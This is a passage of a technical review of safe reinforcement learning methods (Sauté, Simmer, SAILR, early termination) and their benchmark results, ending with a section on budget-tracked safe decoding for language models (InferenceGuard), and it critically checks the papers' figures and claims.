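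$$y_{\text{violation}} = r + r_e .$$

When the time limit is only a convenience of training and the real task would go on, the target should include the value of going on:

$$y_{\text{time limit}} = r + \gamma V(s').$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_e = -1$. A policy that never fails is worth 100. At a time limit, the correct target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, but an algorithm that treats the time limit as a termination uses 1. At a violation, the correct target is $1 + r_e = 0$. If the algorithm treats the violation as a time limit, and the critic values the next state like any other, the target is $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. The agent then has almost no reason to avoid the violation.

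The first mistake lowers the estimated value of good behaviour. If the critic has no information about the remaining time, a limit of 1,000 steps affects its estimate like a 0.1% chance of termination at every step, reducing it from 100 to about 91. A limit of 200 steps reduces it to about 67. The bias also changes during training, because an agent that learns to avoid violations reaches the time limit more often. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, standard PPO often stopped improving at that stage.

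Continuing to bootstrap at time limits removed the problem. A simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a small grid world, a learner that handled time limits incorrectly did much worse when it stored more past experience, because old time-outs no longer matched its current behaviour. With the correction, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

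Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as when a budget covers a shift of fixed length. The target is then the reward alone, whether the episode ends at the time limit or by early termination. The agent should observe the time left, as Sun and colleagues also recommend for budget tasks.

An agent that knows when the episode will end has less future reward to lose as the end approaches. When the one-legged robot could observe the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, gaining a little distance and then falling, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". Under early termination, a violation on the last step forfeits no future reward, so only $r_e$ deters it. If the machine will still exist after the time limit, the designer should bootstrap at the limit and not let the agent observe the time.

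Sun and colleagues' pseudocode uses the target $r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \tilde a, z_c)$ for every step, where $\tilde a$ is the action the actor would take next. Implemented as written, this would be the second mistake, because it bootstraps after violations. The agent would also never correct its estimate for the state $s'$ reached by a violation, because the episode ends there and the agent never experiences what follows. Their code is based on the published TD3 code, so the error may be only in the printed pseudocode.

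### Violations on the way to a safe policy

In a maze, an agent trained with early termination learns that lava is bad by touching it, and termination only limits it to one touch per episode. Sun and colleagues therefore can't be right here that their method solves the violation of constraints during training, a known defect of Lagrangian methods. A Sauté agent also has to exceed its budget before it first receives the penalty, and it can then go on incurring costs until the episode ends.

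Early termination can increase the number of violations. If an untrained agent breaks the limit every ten steps and each violation ends the episode, 100,000 steps of training contain 10,000 violations. Without early termination, the same training would consist of only 100 episodes of 1,000 steps that go over budget, although each may go far over. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, because a reset undoes the damage. But a physical robot could fall 10,000 times, and someone would have to pick it up and perhaps repair it each time.

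The claim is partly right for PointGoal and CarGoal. The budgets there are 25 and 50, and the tightened rule ends each episode after one unit of cost, so no training episode can exceed the original budget, even at the start of training. More generally, if a designer knows the largest cost a single step can incur, they can keep every training episode within budget, whatever the policy does, by ending it as soon as the remaining budget falls below that amount. This does not work for PointGather and the mazes, because the first cost already breaks the limit.

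This rule assumes that stopping causes no harm and adds no further cost. A simulator can reset a car to a new position instantly, but a real car at full speed needs time to brake and may incur further costs as it slows.

### Simmer: starting with a small budget

Simmer, which Sootla and colleagues built on Sauté, starts training with a budget well below the real one and gradually raises it as the agent learns. The agent can thus learn from some penalties without breaking the real limit. For example, if the real budget is 25 and the training budget is 10, an episode that uses 15 brings a penalty.

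Sootla and colleagues chose this approach because smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost in their experiments. They suspect the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

They give two ways to set the budget. The first uses a PI controller, a standard device in engineering that responds to the current error and to the sum of past errors. Let $d_k^{\text{ref}}$ be the budget that a preset schedule gives for round $k$, and $c_k$ the cost observed in that round. For an almost-sure constraint, $c_k$ is the highest total of any episode. (The published listing has a function of the remaining budget in its place, but the explanation beside it uses the cost.) The controller first calculates a smoothed error,

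$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - c_k, \qquad w_k = (1-\tau)\,w_{k-1} + \tau\, e_k,$$

and then a change in the budget,

$$u_k^{\text{raw}} = K_p\, w_k + K_i \sum_{i=k-T_i}^{k} w_i + K_{aw}\,\big(u_{k-1} - u_{k-1}^{\text{raw}}\big),$$

$$u_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(u_k^{\text{raw}}, -u_{\max}, u_{\max}\big), \qquad d_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_k + u_k,\; d^{\text{start}},\; d^{\text{target}}\big).$$

The constants $K_p$ and $K_i$ set how strongly the controller reacts to the present and the past. The $K_{aw}$ term stops the sum from building up while the change is at its maximum, because that buildup would make the controller slow to react to new violations.

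In the pendulum experiments, $K_p$ was 0.01, $K_i$ was 0.005, and $\tau$ was so close to 1 that there was almost no smoothing. If the schedule gives 20 and the highest episode cost in each of ten rounds is 14, the error is 6 each time, so by the tenth round the budget rises by $0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36$. If a single episode in the next round then has a cost of 50, the error is −30, the sum of errors falls from 60 to 30, and the budget falls by 0.15 instead of rising.

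The second way, Q-Simmer, learns when to change the budget. It treats a short list of budgets as the states of a small decision problem of its own, with three actions. The rewards are:

| Cost in the last round | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

After each round, Q-Simmer updates its value for the action $a$ that it took at budget $d$:

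$$Q(d,a) \leftarrow (1-\ell)\,Q(d,a) + \ell\,\Big(\rho + \max_b Q(d',b)\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the reward from the table, $d'$ is the new budget and $\ell$ is the learning rate, 0.05 in the experiments. It takes the action with the highest value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. There is no discount, so the values keep growing as long as the rewards are positive, and only the differences between actions carry information. The problem also changes as the agent improves. Sootla and colleagues found that higher learning rates worked better, perhaps because Q-Simmer then forgets outdated results faster.

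### What Simmer achieved

The first tests used a pendulum that had to swing up while avoiding a range of angles on one side. Both versions of Simmer had considerably fewer training episodes that broke the limit than Sauté PPO did. The PI controller version did better than Q-Simmer, but it had more help, because the researchers had to give it a schedule for when to raise the budget.

Sootla and colleagues tried the same task with a constraint on the average cost. Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging, but when it could observe the remaining budget, its average cost almost never exceeded the limit, and there was no need to raise the budget gradually. They suggest that observing the budget helps because the agent always knows how close it is to the limit, whereas otherwise it learns of a violation only after the episode.

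The largest tests used six Safety Gym tasks, in which a point robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. The constraint was again on the average cost, with a limit of 25. The comparison was with PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a controller. Simmer used the same algorithm, with the remaining budget in the state and a budget that rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The cost per 1,000 steps covers the whole of training:

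| Task | Cost per 1,000 steps, Simmer | Cost per 1,000 steps, PID Lagrangian | Final reward, Simmer | Final reward, PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 17.7 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| PointButton | 18.3 | 25.6 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| PointPush | 17.7 | 22.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| CarGoal | 17.8 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| CarButton | 18.1 | 25.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| CarPush | 14.4 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

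Simmer reduced the safety cost accumulated during training by 22% to 30%. Final rewards were mostly similar given their variation, though Simmer's was noticeably lower in CarGoal. Sootla and colleagues write that Simmer generally had lower safety costs at the end of training too, but their figures show this in only two of the six tasks.

The schedule alone would produce almost exactly this reduction during training. An agent that uses its whole budget in four equal stages of 10, 15, 20 and 25 has an average cost of 17.5 per episode, which is also its cost per 1,000 steps because episodes last about that long. Four of the six results are between 17.7 and 18.1. Simmer therefore kept to the smaller budgets while they applied, but these figures are no evidence that it explored more safely than its budget required. A comparison with PID Lagrangian at a fixed budget of 17.5 would have tested that.

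Raising the budget gradually also takes time. Each stage lasted 200 rounds of 53,248 steps, so the agent started training with the full budget only after about 32 million steps. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge this delay, which arises because the method in effect learns a series of safe policies one after another.

They also concede that an initial burst of violations is "an inevitable reality" of their approach. A smaller starting budget shrinks the burst, but they see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions about the environment. An agent with no prior knowledge can exceed even the real budget in its first episode, however early the penalty starts.

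### Stopping the agent before the violation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) makes such assumptions. Its algorithm, SAILR, blocks an action if it looks too dangerous and hands control to a backup policy $\mu$, such as one that brakes. The learner treats this as an early termination of the episode with a reward of −1, although the backup policy is still steering the robot to safety.

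The designer has to know which states are unsafe and supply a backup policy that is safe from the starting position. It doesn't have to be good at the task, or safe everywhere. SAILR also needs an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy then takes over. It intervenes if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, if the action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.02$, SAILR blocks an action with a risk of 4% if the backup policy would have a risk of 1%. If the backup policy would fail 90% of the time anyway, SAILR lets the agent try an action with the same risk. A rule that looked only at the risk itself would hand control to a backup policy that can no longer help.

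The small penalty of −1 is enough because the intervention rule always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent about to trigger an intervention can do better by choosing a permitted action. Every optimal policy for the rewritten task therefore avoids interventions, whatever the size of the negative penalty. Early termination at the violation does not guarantee this, because once a car can no longer stop in time, all its actions lead to the violation. The penalty must then be large enough to make the agent choose a different action earlier.

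For training, Wagener and colleagues prove that whatever policy the learner proposes, the risk with interventions is at most

$$\bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start state $s_0$. The number $\sigma$ measures how far the estimates can understate the risk from one step to the next. Risk is a discounted probability, so early failures count more.

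This is a guarantee from the first step of training, which neither early termination nor Sauté can offer, but it requires great accuracy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term multiplies errors by 100. Even with perfect estimates, a threshold of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the permitted risk. With a threshold of 0.01, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk.

After training, the agent has to manage without interventions. If its policy falls short of the best return in the rewritten task by $\varepsilon$, the bound on its risk rises by the same number. In a task where the most an agent can earn is 100, a policy that falls short by just 1 has no guarantee at all. Its loss of reward compared with any other policy $\pi^*$ is at most

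$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would have triggered an intervention. If that probability is 10%, the bound on the loss is 20 plus $\varepsilon$. An overcautious backup policy thus keeps the agent away from good strategies it might have used safely.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that earns reward for circling fast but must stay in a narrower zone, and on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must keep the height of one body part within a set range. They compared it with CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and a variant of that Lagrangian method that learns to filter out unsafe actions. On the point robot, SAILR had fewer training violations than all three, and its final policies were safer and earned more reward. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer training violations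 and earned about as much reward as CPO. The comparison somewhat favours SAILR, because it had a backup policy and, in most versions, a model of the robot's motion, while the other methods started with neither.

Violations during training and violations by the final policy need separate counts, as SAILR's results on the half-cheetah show. With a simple rule based only on the predicted height after the next action, SAILR had no violations during training. But when the researchers removed the interventions, the trained policy was consistently unsafe. The researchers think the rule sometimes left the agent without any permitted action, so the agent could learn to run into interventions after collecting enough reward. A version that used predictions several steps ahead was safe both during and after training.

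### How tests from 2026 count violations

Recent papers report training violations in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which method looks safer. Suppose one agent exceeds its budget by 1 unit in each of 200 training episodes, and another exceeds it by 100 units in each of 10 episodes. The first agent has 20 times as many violations, but its total excess is one fifth as large.

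*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of training episodes with at least one forbidden action. Its method learns which actions are permissible in each state and blocks the rest. The share is somewhat higher at the start, when the method hasn't yet learned what to block, then quickly falls to near zero. Throughout training, it stays lower than for PPO and Lagrangian PPO.

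*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports the point in training by which 90% of violations have occurred. Violations became much rarer in the later stages. Stricter safety requirements led to more violations, as expected when more of the task is off limits.

*CAPSULE* (2026) reports far fewer violations than a Lagrangian method and other baselines, but it counts them in ten separate test episodes after each update. These counts measure how safe each intermediate policy is and exclude violations in the episodes that the agent learned from.

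In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe methods, including a Sauté version of PPO, for 500 million steps, with ten runs per task and a budget of 25. They call a final policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below the budget, no matter how far the method exceeded the budget during training. They report constraint violations during training separately.

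## Whether the trained policies stay within budget

Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a double pendulum, moving a robot arm, and driving a small robot to a goal. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, or 25 for PETS, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment. They plotted the whole distribution of costs, which suits an almost-sure constraint because even rare episodes over budget violate it.

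### The pendulum and the robot arm

In the swing-up task the budget was 30. Sootla and colleagues added the Sauté wrapper to PPO, TRPO (trust region policy optimization, which CPO extends) and SAC (soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience), all ordinary algorithms. None of the three Sauté versions went over budget in any test episode, whereas CPO and all three Lagrangian versions did in some. Sauté SAC performed best overall, but the gap in reward between the Sauté and Lagrangian versions was smallest for TRPO, which is one reason the later tests used only TRPO and its variants.

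The wrapper also worked with PETS and with MBPO, a second algorithm that learns a model. Both stayed within budget but lost some reward. Every test episode in this task began with the pendulum hanging almost straight down, so the tests cover a narrow range of situations.

In the reacher task, a two-jointed arm must avoid an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 10. The box plots show that Sauté TRPO stayed within budget in every episode, while Lagrangian TRPO and CPO did so only on average. The appendix reports costs during training. Sauté's average was 4.5 and its 99th percentile was 9.1, while the 99th percentiles for the four constrained alternatives were between 10.9 and 17.4. Sauté's reward was less than 1% below that of unconstrained TRPO, but the rewards of all the methods were about that close together.

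As printed, the cost formula gives at least 75 for every step inside the unsafe region, so an episode's total cost should be either zero or at least 75. The 99th percentile therefore cannot be 9.1 if it describes single episodes. Either the formula has a misprint or the percentiles describe averages over many episodes, in which case they provide little evidence about whether the policies satisfy an almost-sure constraint.

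### Why the average hides so much in the double pendulum

On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40 and episodes of up to 200 steps, Sauté TRPO did best overall. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO kept to the budget only on average, and some of their episodes looked like those of unconstrained TRPO.

The cost formula explains much of this. The cost is 1 per step when the first pole leans 25 degrees to one side, and it falls to zero 50 degrees either side of that angle. An upright pole therefore incurs a cost of 0.5 per step. The task reward is at most about 1 per step, so balancing upright for a full episode earns a reward of roughly 200 and incurs a cost of 100. At that rate, the agent uses up a budget of 40 in about 80 steps.

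The published results fit this estimate. With a penalty of $n = 100$, half the usual value, Sauté TRPO earned 79.3 on average, with a cost of 37.7. The policy seems to balance the pendulum until the budget is nearly gone and then let it fall, which ends the episode in the standard version of the task.

A policy that balances for all 200 steps in 40% of episodes and drops the pendulum immediately in the rest also has an average cost of 40 and an average reward of 80. An average constraint does not favor the steady policy over this erratic one, so which of them the learner finds depends on the details of training. Sootla and colleagues tried a range of settings for Lagrangian TRPO and found none that did much better than the default.

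They also removed each half of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like unconstrained TRPO. Without the safety state, its costs and reward were both much lower, and they suggest that it left part of the budget unspent as a precaution. That makes sense if the task is to stop after about 80 steps, because an agent that can't observe its budget can't use it to decide when to stop.

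Policies trained with a budget of 60 units and then run with 40 or 80 performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outlying episodes. If the task was again the double pendulum, as the scaling of the plots suggests, generalising is easy here because an agent that has learned to stop when little budget is left can follow the same rule whatever budget it started with.

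### Outliers in Safety Gym

The hardest of the original tests came from Safety Gym, where a point robot or a car has to reach a goal near an unsafe region. Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of this region because random placement could produce problems with no safe solution. The budget was 20.

In the finished Sauté policies, a few episodes still went over budget. In a few others the robot stayed safe but did badly at the task, which pulled down the average reward. The appendix again gives figures from training:

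| Method | Point: reward | Point: mean cost | Point: 99th percentile | Car: reward | Car: mean cost | Car: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 2.89 | 16.2 | 55.1 | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68.0 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 2.96 | 19.2 | 55.1 | 2.91 | 16.7 | 64.1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.90 | 18.2 | 59.8 | 2.91 | 13.7 | 83.0 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 58.0 | 2.91 | 16.8 | 73.0 |
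| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.90 | 0.9 | 33.0 | 2.72 | 1.0 | 39.0 |

Sauté gave up about 5% of the reward and avoided nearly all of the cost, but the car figures show that some episodes still broke the budget of 20. The mean cost was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero, so at most about 1% of episodes had any cost, and those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22.

The comparison with Lagrangian TRPO and CPO is less informative than it looks. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so an agent could ignore the constraint and still meet it on average, and both methods more or less did. The result fairly shows that an average limit of 20 doesn't protect single episodes. But a designer who wanted that protection from a Lagrangian method would have set a much lower limit, which Sootla and colleagues didn't test. They also tuned Sauté for these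 tasks but ran Lagrangian TRPO and CPO with default settings.

The CVaR method is the better comparison for Sauté because its constraint applies to the worst episodes. It is implemented as a limit on the mean cost of the worst 1%. For the point robot, the CVaR method's 99th percentile cost was 33, so that mean was at least 33, above the limit of 20. Sauté came closer to meeting this constraint than the CVaR method did.

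### How much 500 clean episodes can prove

Sootla and colleagues write that the Sauté policies for the swing-up task are safe "with probability one". Their tests can't establish this. If a policy goes over budget with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $N$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

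$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | Violation rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 100 episodes of one policy are therefore consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%. Pooling all five policies lowers that limit to 0.6%. This is a real achievement for a learned controller, but well short of the standard that Sootla and colleagues set with their example of landing an aircraft. Supporting a rate of one in ten million would require about 30 million episodes without a violation.

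Pooling also makes the 0.6% an average rate across these five policies. Someone who wants to use Sauté will train a new policy, so the relevant sample is the five training runs. Five safe policies out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. If one run in four produced an unsafe policy, all five would still be safe 24% of the time.

The pendulum tasks allow a better test because their motion is deterministic. If the trained policy is also deterministic, episodes differ only in their starting position, which a few numbers describe. A researcher could test a fine grid of starting positions and look for the worst one, which would be more convincing than a random sample of the same size.

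### OmniSafe's results

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports tests of the library's own versions of Sauté, Simmer and early termination on 14 tasks. In six of the tasks, a simulated animal or robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. In the other eight, a point robot or car has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The budget was 25, and each method trained for 10 million steps.

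The next table shows how many tasks had an average cost of at most 25, and gives the average reward over the eight navigation tasks.

| Method | Speed tasks within budget (of 6) | Navigation tasks within budget (of 8) | Mean navigation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 0 | 0 | 25.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 5 | 2 | 8.0 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sauté PPO | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
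| Sauté TRPO | 6 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Simmer PPO | 6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Simmer TRPO | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Early-terminated PPO | 6 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Early-terminated TRPO | 6 | 8 | 10.2 |

The results on the speed tasks support Sootla and colleagues fairly well. Sauté PPO had average costs between 16 and 19, with a small spread, except in one task where its agent hardly moved. Its rewards were mostly slightly lower than those of Lagrangian PPO, for example 2,979 against 3,262 for the four-legged Ant.

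The results were different in the navigation tasks, where Sauté kept its average cost within budget more often than the Lagrangian methods or CPO but got less than half the reward of the Lagrangian version of the same algorithm. In all four button tasks, its reward was negative with both PPO and TRPO, so the agent had learned little beyond caution. In two of them, Sauté PPO also had a cost of about 50.

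Sauté PPO also failed to meet the almost-sure constraint. In the easier car-and-goal task, its mean cost was 21.7, with a standard deviation of 29.1. If every result had been between 0 and the budget of 25, the standard deviation could have been at most about 8.5, so some results must have been well over the budget. By the same calculation, Sauté PPO exceeded the budget in at least six of the eight navigation tasks, and Sauté TRPO in at least five. Because the hazards are placed at random, some of these tasks may have no policy that is safe in every episode, in which case the "probability one" guarantee doesn't apply to them.

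Simmer did no better than Sauté overall. It kept the average within budget in one more task with TRPO but in two fewer with PPO.

With early termination, every average cost is within budget, and the navigation rewards are the highest of any constrained method in the table. But in 10 of the 16 navigation results, the cost is exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero, which can only happen if every test episode stopped when its cost reached 25. These policies would have gone over budget if the cut-off had not ended the episodes.

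This still has some value if an operator can stop the real robot at the same point, because the robot then stays within budget whatever the policy does. The value depends on how much the robot achieves before it is stopped. In the easier car-and-button task, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 17.5 at a cost of 374. Stopping it at a cost of 25 would leave a reward of about 1.2, if reward and cost build up evenly. The policy trained with early termination earned 4.5. Across the five tasks in which early-terminated PPO always hit the limit, it earned between 1.5 and 3.8 times the reward of a stopped PPO agent, by the same estimate. So the agent learned to earn more reward within the budget, but it still used up the budget before the episode ended.

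The cut-off doesn't explain the results in the speed tasks. With the Ant, early-terminated TRPO earned a reward of 3,053 at an average cost of 0.4, while Lagrangian TRPO earned 3,042 at a cost of 19.5. In four of the six speed tasks, both early-terminated versions had average costs below 4. An agent can obey a speed limit at every step once it has learned how, and one that keeps breaking it loses most of the episode.

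These results only partly support Sun and colleagues' report that early termination earned the highest reward in both PointGoal and CarGoal. In OmniSafe's version of CarGoal, early-terminated TRPO earned the highest reward (22.1) of the methods that stayed within budget. In PointGoal it earned 16.3, while a PID Lagrangian method earned 19.2. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used TD3 with a recurrent network and mostly ended episodes at the first cost.

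OmniSafe's *Case Study* looks at costs throughout training in four tasks and reports smaller extremes for Sauté PPO than for Lagrangian PPO. Before plotting, however, the developers removed all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is harmless when assessing an average constraint, but it removes the evidence needed to assess an almost-sure constraint, because the most extreme episodes are the ones that violate it.

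### Why Sauté did badly in CRAX

Sauté's worst results so far are on the *CRAX* benchmark, which also has a budget of 25. Tomilin and colleagues found that Sauté PPO kept its average cost below the budget in three of eight tasks at the easiest level, two at the middle level and one at the hardest. Lagrangian PPO did so in seven, eight and eight tasks, respectively. Sauté is designed to meet a stricter constraint than the average that CRAX measures, so it should have passed more easily.

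The six cases in which Sauté stayed within budget overstate how well it limits cost. In three of them, unconstrained PPO was within budget too. The other three all came from one task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target among hazards. At the easiest level of that task, Sauté had the highest reward of any safe method (177, at a cost of 6). In most other tasks it behaved much like unconstrained PPO.

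Tomilin and colleagues trace the problem to the safety discount factor $\gamma_l$. They set it to 0.99, whereas Sootla and colleagues always used 1. In a separate test with three training runs per setting, they varied it:

| $\gamma_l$ | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Point Push: reward | Point Push: cost | Reacher: reward | Reacher: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 | 99.8 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 194.4 | 102.2 |
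| 0.99 | 34.6 | 93.6 | 16.6 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −5.1 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 11.4 |

At 0.95 the agent ignored the constraint, and at 0.999 it was safe but achieved almost nothing in two of the three tasks. No experiment used a value of 1.

The discount probably matters so much because it bounds the total of a steady cost. At $\gamma_l = 0.99$, an agent that incurs a cost of $c$ at every step has a discounted total of at most $100c$. If the wrapper used 25 as the discounted budget without rescaling it, the agent could incur 0.25 at every step forever and stay within budget. Its undiscounted total would be 250 over an episode of 1,000 steps and 500 over one of 2,000, which are ten and twenty times what the benchmark allowed.

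All 24 of Sauté's average costs in CRAX are below the allowance calculated this way. The closest is for a humanoid robot with a speed limit, which had a cost of 480 against an allowance of 500, while unconstrained PPO had 1,153. For the arm, whose episodes last only 200 steps, the allowance is about 58. Unconstrained PPO exceeds that at every level, so the constraint had an effect in this task, which is the one where Sauté was safe. This circumstantial evidence suggests that the agents mostly kept to the budget they were given, which was far looser than the one they were scored on.

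Sauté also did badly at a discount of 0.999, so too low a discount can't be the only cause. The size of the penalty mattered too. In Point Goal at $\gamma_l = 0.99$, raising the penalty from 1 to 20 per step cut the cost from 94 to 12 but also cut the reward from 35 to −11. The results were also unstable. With what appear to be the same settings, the arm's reward averaged 177 over the ten runs of the main comparison and only 25 over the three runs of this test.

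### First-person video and hard limits

In an earlier benchmark, *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained Sauté PPO and five other methods on six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only a first-person view. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and they used five runs of 500 million steps each. They conclude that Sauté exceeded the cost limit in several tasks, but they don't explain its results.

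In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task of carrying weapons back to base without overloading has a cost budget of 50. Sauté stayed within budget at every level, with costs between 30 and 38, but its reward at the easiest level was only 2.3. Staying within budget did not require such a low reward, since at that level PID Lagrangian earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8 and the paper's newer method earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8.

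Sauté did worse on other tasks. In one, the agent descends into a cave and incurs a cost when it falls too far. At the easiest level, Sauté had a cost of 424 and PID Lagrangian had 44. In another, with platforms above lava, the costs at the hardest level were 247 and 49. The costs of PID Lagrangian suggest that the budgets are 50 for three of the tasks and 5 for the others. If so, Sauté was within budget in 7 of the 18 settings.

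CRAX, HASARD and OmniSafe's main comparison all report average costs, which is the wrong measure for a method that promises safety in every episode. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, the probability that an episode is safe, in tests on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It also makes the comparison fairer by setting every competing method's cost limit to zero. Because costs can't be negative, the average can be zero only if an episode's cost is zero with probability 1, so the average and almost-sure constraints become the same. The ten competing methods include CPO and several Lagrangian methods, but neither Sauté nor early termination.

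## Budget tracking in language model decoding

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Sauté method to this process by treating each token as an action and each response as an episode with its own safety budget. Two of the paper's six authors had also worked on Sauté.

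Developers usually make a model more helpful and less harmful by training it further on human preferences. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Ji and colleagues argue that this training is expensive and prone to overfitting. In their method, InferenceGuard, the model generates many continuations of a response and a separate program chooses among them, without changing the weights.

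### Text as a decision process

The state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, so the only randomness is in the language model's choice of tokens. A reward model scores the finished response for helpfulness. A cost model scores harm and can score an unfinished response. The safety state $z_t$ follows the Sauté update, except that rewards and costs share one discount factor. Ji and colleagues set this factor to 0.999, so an unused budget of 10 grows to about 11.4 over 128 tokens. The reward becomes $-n$ once $z_t \le 0$.

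Because the transitions are deterministic, the almost-sure constraint is easier to meet than it is for a robot subject to random disturbances. Some policy can meet it for a given prompt if at least one possible response stays within budget, and a refusal may be enough. InferenceGuard gives a score of $-n$ to every response that exceeds the budget, so $n$ only has to be large enough that every safe response scores higher.

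### Predicting how a response will end

The safety state on its own is little help in choosing single tokens. Ji and colleagues considered adding it to ARGS and RE-Control, two existing methods that steer a model token by token, but found that it had no influence until the budget ran out, when it was too late to recover. InferenceGuard instead compares blocks of 32 tokens and can use a critic to predict how an unfinished response will end.

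The critic is a network with about 0.7 billion parameters. Its input is the language model's internal representation of the text, plus the safety state. It outputs $f_1$, the probability that the response will finish with some budget left, and $f_2$, the reward the response will earn. To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the model write five responses to each training prompt and scored them with the reward and cost models. They kept the two outputs separate so that they could change $n$ without retraining.

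The critic learns what happens when the model finishes a response without help. But during the search, the program intervenes after every block, so the critic might reject a response that the program could have rescued.

The search works as follows:

1. The model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The program scores each continuation.
3. If none is safe, the program forbids every token that the failed continuations used at the same position, and the model writes 128 new ones.
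4. The program keeps the best 32 and returns to step 1, until the response is complete.

With the critic, the score in step 2 is

$$E = \begin{cases} \gamma^T r & \text{if the response is finished and } z_T > 0,\\ f_2 & \text{if it is unfinished and } f_1 > 0.5,\\ -n & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward of the finished response and $T$ its length. If the cost model can score partial responses, the program can use those scores directly and do without the critic.

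Suppose the budget is 10, $n = 100$, and there is no discounting. Continuation A would finish the response with a reward of 8 and add a cost of 9. Continuation B would finish it with a reward of 6 and add a cost of 2. The table compares InferenceGuard's scores with those of a Lagrangian method at two fixed prices:

| Scoring rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety state, 7 units left | −100 | 6 | B |
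| Safety state, 10 units left | 8 | 6 | A |
| Fixed price of 5 | −37 | −4 | B |
| Fixed price of 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 | A |

With 7 units of the budget left, choosing A exceeds the budget by 2. With the full budget, A is safe and gets more reward than the alternative. A fixed penalty per unit always leads to the same choice, however much of the budget the earlier text has used. A penalty of 5 rules out A even when the full budget is available, which gives up reward, while a penalty of 0.2 selects A even when only 7 units are left, which exceeds the budget. Ji and colleagues observed the loss of reward in their experiments, where Lagrangian methods were too cautious with answers that were already safe.

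### What the theorem covers

The theorem extends the Sauté results to the model's internal representation, including safety with probability one if the best policy under an infinite penalty has a finite value. It applies Sauté's conditions on the reshaped reward and the transitions to each token separately, and also requires the internal representation to determine the reward and the next state exactly as the text does. The best policy that uses the internal representation is then also best for the original text, at least among policies that depend on the text only through that representation.

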